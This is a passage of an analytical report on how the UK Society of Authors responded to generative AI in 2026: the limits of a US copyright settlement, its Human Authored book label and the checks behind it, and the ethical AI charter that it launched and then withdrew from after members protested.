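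Some authors will get nothing from the settlement. The Authors Guild (2026) called on publishers to compensate writers whose books they had failed to register, and to give up their claims on books long out of print. The Guild described the settlement as the largest in copyright history but said it did not come close to repairing the harm.

Ganley also valued the case as evidence, telling the Lords it proved that developers could disclose their data. The settlement site does let authors search for their books, but it took a lawsuit to produce that list, and the list covers only one company.

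The settlement doesn't bind British courts or oblige Meta or anyone else to pay, and the American ruling on training went against authors. In the closest British case, Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy if brought into the UK, but only if it contained copies of the works. There was no evidence that Stability's image generator did. That judgment was under appeal when the government reported in March 2026.

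The CRA points individual creators to the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, which a single writer can afford. The writer would still have to show that the company copied the book in Britain, or that its model contains or reproduces the text.

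## The Human Authored label and the withdrawn charter on AI use

No law made AI companies disclose their training data or label their models' output, so the SoA tried two voluntary measures in 2026. Human Authored, launched in March, lets authors mark a book as written by a person, and more than 1,400 authors took it up in its first six months. The Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries, launched in October, was a pledge for publishers, agents and other organisations, but the SoA left it after a week.

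### What the Human Authored label means

To use the label, an SoA member registers a book for free and signs a declaration that generative AI did not produce it. The author can then put the logo on the back cover, and readers can look the book up in a public database. Wiggin explains that authors may still use AI for "assistive purposes" such as spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming or research.

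The scheme covers only text, so it does not yet help the union's illustrators, a quarter of whom had reported losing work to AI in the January 2024 survey. The terms also exclude anything first published before 2020 (Edwards, *Proud to be a Human Author*, 2026), presumably because nobody would suspect a language model of writing it.

The idea came from the Authors Guild in the United States, which started its own scheme for members in January 2025. According to the Guild's *Annual Report 2025*, the two organisations developed a new logo together, and in March 2026 the Guild opened its scheme to any author with a book published in the United States. Which organisation registers a book depends on where it was published, not where the author lives. A British novelist with an American edition can therefore pay the Guild $10 and register without joining, but a novelist published only in Britain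 has to belong to the SoA.

In the United States, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI text in a book. Software may correct an author's spelling and grammar, but a book doesn't qualify if AI has rewritten whole sentences. Authors may brainstorm with AI only "at a very high level", and using it to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the scheme even if the book contains no generated sentences. Translations and audiobooks need their own certificates, so a publisher cannot use the author's certificate to pass off a machine translation as human work. Wiggin mentions no comparable limit on brainstorming in Britain, so the rules there may be slightly less strict even though the logo is the same.

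The Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) reports Ganley's view that authors should not have to label their own work, and that technology companies and internet booksellers ought to label AI output. Until they did, she said, the overwhelming majority of members were interested in a label of their own. The SoA called the scheme a "sticking plaster" in a statement that appeared in a Guardian editorial reposted by Currier.

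She is right that labelling AI books would be more useful. Readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a Human Authored logo, because a novel's author may never have heard of the scheme. But anyone selling machine-written novels as their own work has good reason to hide it, so a label for AI books needs a law, or a retailer willing to enforce it. The SoA could provide neither, but it could offer honest authors a logo straight away.

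### Checks and take-up

The Guild does not examine books before it registers them, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It checks authors' identities instead, limits how many new titles each may register in a year, and asks the public to report misuse. The logo is its registered certification mark, so it can sue people who use it without permission or lie to get it. Wiggin's summary of the British scheme mentions a signed declaration but no check on it.

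Critics have called this an honour system. The Guild answers that authors already promise their publishers that a book is original, and that publishers rely on the promise without verifying it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a publisher works closely with the author and can often withhold money if the promise is false. Someone who suspects a false label has much less evidence, perhaps only a chatbot's reply left in the text by mistake.

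AI detectors could help a little. Chakrabarty and colleagues used one in their study of self-published novels, where a few mistakes among thousands of books would hardly change the averages. But a single mistake could ruin an innocent author, so a detector is better for choosing which registrations to investigate than for settling a case. For now, the label is good evidence that a person wrote the book if the author has a reputation to lose, but weak evidence if they publish under a new name every month.

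*Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that over 1,400 authors had joined the scheme and registered more than 2,000 books by 10 September 2026. Those authors are about one in nine of the SoA's members. The Guild is larger, with 17,500 members, but only about 1,250 authors registered in the first year of its scheme. They registered nearly 4,000 titles, about three each, while the British authors averaged fewer than one and a half. The Guild accepts books of any age, which probably explains much of the difference.

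This is a respectable start for a union scheme, but readers will seldom see the logo among the millions of e-books on Amazon. Dillon writes that the SoA hopes to include illustrated works, admit non-members later and persuade sister organisations abroad to start their own schemes. The Writers' Union of Canada uses the same name for its *Human Authored Program*, and the Australian Society of Authors was discussing a label with the SoA and the Guild in March.

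### What organisations promised under the Charter

The Charter concerned the companies that authors work for. Davis names six organisations behind it: the SoA, the CRA, the Authors Guild, and the writers' societies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Ganley runs the SoA and chairs the CRA.

The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) contains four commitments. Signatories would promote "responsible and ethical use" of generative AI, balancing its benefits against its effects on people and the planet. They would follow best practice as it developed. When they used AI, they would use it "for good", for instance to make creative work more accessible or help more creators find an audience. They would also be mindful of jobs, livelihoods and the environment, and invest in people's skills.

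Best practice in the Charter meant UNESCO's ten principles for responsible AI and the CLEAR framework from the "Brave New World?" report. CLEAR stands for consent, licensing, ethical use, accountability and remuneration, and the Charter's version adds attribution alongside consent. A publisher can ask its own authors for consent, but it can't make OpenAI pay for the books used to train its models. The Charter acknowledged that developers had built most commercial language models from copyright work without permission or payment. It asked signatories only to favour licensed services "where viable alternatives exist", so a publisher could sign and keep using ChatGPT.

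Under the charter's six practical steps, signatories would train their staff, assess the risks of each use of AI, write a policy on permitted use and disclosure, and put it on their website. They would seek consent before using a creator's work to train a model or to make a new work from it. They would also say where AI content formed a material part of a published work, and ask creators to be equally open with them.

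The step on consent was the most substantial. Signatories promised not to use existing or commissioned work in generative AI systems without the rightsholder's permission, which should stop an editor from pasting a manuscript into a chatbot for a summary. However, the rightsholder is not always the author. If an illustrator had signed over the copyright to the publisher, the publisher could use the work in these systems without the illustrator's permission and still keep the promise.

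Translators had even less protection. A publisher that wanted to translate a novel by machine would need permission from whoever held the rights in the novel, but not from the translator it would otherwise have hired. Signatories' only promise on displacement was to "prioritise" uses that support human creativity over those that erode it.

None of the commitments or steps came with a deadline, an inspection or a penalty. An organisation joined by filling in a short form on which someone confirmed they were its legal representative. The first seven signatories were the SoA, its counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the publisher Alma Books, and two organisations called Common Field and Etched Tech. The Authors Guild and the CRA, which had helped write the Charter, were not among them, and neither were any of the large publishing groups.

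### The launch and the members' protest

The SoA launched the Charter on 14 October 2026 with the support of well-known novelists. Kazuo Ishiguro said it was vitally important for the creative industry to have a set of principles it could debate and keep under review. Tracy Chevalier called it "a step in the right direction towards transparency", and complained about authors who let AI write their books and publishers who issue AI books with no author. Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, who chairs the management committee, said she would encourage all her publishers to sign.

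Many members were furious. The novelist KJ Charles described "howling rage" on Bluesky, where the SoA's announcement drew a flood of hostile replies. On 15 October, Ganley apologised that the SoA had "clearly failed to communicate its purpose". Charles replied the next day with an open letter to her. In a post titled *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, Charles wrote that blaming poor communication does not work well on people who read for a living.

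Ganley argued that more and more publishing organisations were using generative AI "in the shadows", where nobody could monitor it or understand its effects. The SoA could not protect authors alone, so it wanted every publisher to state publicly whether, how and where it used AI. Some organisations thought they had good reason to use AI for tasks such as analysing data or writing summaries. The Charter would push them to limit the harm, while the union continued to oppose generative AI and seek redress for past copying.

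Charles thought this "jawdroppingly naive", arguing that publishers that use AI to cut staff intend to put people out of work, and that they already know about the environmental damage and don't care. No such publisher would read the Charter and decide to retrain the copy editors it was about to sack. But it could sign the Charter and advertise itself as ethical with the SoA's approval, without anyone checking what it did.

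This argument is convincing for a company that has already decided to replace people, but less so for one where staff have got into the habit of pasting manuscripts into a chatbot without anyone considering whether they should. Training and a written policy might well change that habit, which seems to be part of what Ganley meant by use in the shadows. Charles also went too far in saying that the Charter required no action. Anyone can check whether a signatory has put an AI policy on its website, and an author could quote the policy back to a publisher that broke it.

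A serious weakness in Ganley's argument is that a publisher with something to hide has no reason to sign a voluntary pledge of openness. A pledge can put pressure on such publishers if nearly all their competitors have signed, because authors then start to wonder about those that haven't. Alma Books was the only established book publisher on the first list, so the Charter was far from having that effect.

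Charles had a stronger argument about the use of the union's name. When a publisher says it has signed the Society of Authors' charter on ethical AI, most writers will assume that the Society has some reason to trust it, but the SoA would have had only a completed form to go on. Human Authored also relies on people's word, but each author makes a definite, true-or-false claim about one book. A publisher's promise to be mindful of jobs is so vague that the publisher could sack half its designers and still claim to have kept it.

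Charles also complained that, as far as anyone could tell, none of the writers' organisations had consulted their members before signing. Ganley's statement does not mention any consultation. The SoA's elected committee can set policy without a ballot, so it probably broke no rule. But in May 2024 members had voted almost unanimously against the use of their work to train AI, in a resolution that did not cover how publishers might use the resulting AI products. The committee had every reason to expect strong feelings, and asking members first would have been the obvious precaution.

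### Whether Ganley contradicted herself

Charles also objected that the Charter's existence concedes that generative AI can be used ethically. Yet Ganley had told members that it could never be truly ethical, a day after she invited organisations to pledge to use it ethically.

The two positions are more compatible than Charles allowed. Someone can think a practice is wrong and still want rules to limit the damage, as a pacifist can support a ban on bombing hospitals. The Charter said something similar: truly ethical generative AI depended on correcting problems such as unlicensed copying and environmental harm, and the drafters hoped the guidelines would reduce the risks until then.

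Ganley assured members that "we do not encourage generative AI use", but one declared aim of the Charter was "to encourage the ethical adoption of generative AI services", and its first commitment was to promote ethical use. These statements conflict, and better communication would not have fixed that. Her "never" was also stronger than anything in the Charter, which allowed that reform could make the technology ethical.

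Human Authored is also somewhat at odds with the "never", since the SoA lets members use its logo even if they brainstorm and do research with AI. The union's actual position seems to be that some uses are tolerable but none is blameless. That view is coherent, but hard to express in a document with "ethical" in the title.

Ganley's statement of 15 October reads like a defence of a different document, in which publishers would declare what they use AI for. Three of the charter's six practical steps concern disclosure, but none of its four main commitments mentions it. A plain register of AI use would have met her stated purpose and avoided the objection that the SoA was calling signatories ethical, though it would still have depended on publishers volunteering the truth.

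### The survey and the withdrawal

The SoA soon recognised that the wording was a problem. By 19 October it had put up a short survey, the Society of Authors' *AI Charter feedback form* (2026). It first asked members whether a charter encouraging accountability for AI use had any value in principle. It then asked what they would change, and suggested removing "ethical" from the title or replacing the word "promote". It did not ask whether the SoA should leave the Charter, though members could say so in a box for other comments.

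The SoA withdrew from the Charter anyway on 21 October. Davis's update, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), said this was to allow time to listen to members' views and concerns. The union did not say that the Charter was wrong, and it kept the survey open. Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), on the website of a company that sells AI writing tools, reported that Ganley would take members' views back to the Charter's other partners. She seems to have hoped for a revised version rather than given up on the idea.

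The decision applied only to the SoA, and the other signatories had joined independently. Ganley had promised a discussion of the Charter at the annual general meeting on 19 November, and the withdrawal notice left the next steps to that meeting. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether members wanted a better charter or no charter.
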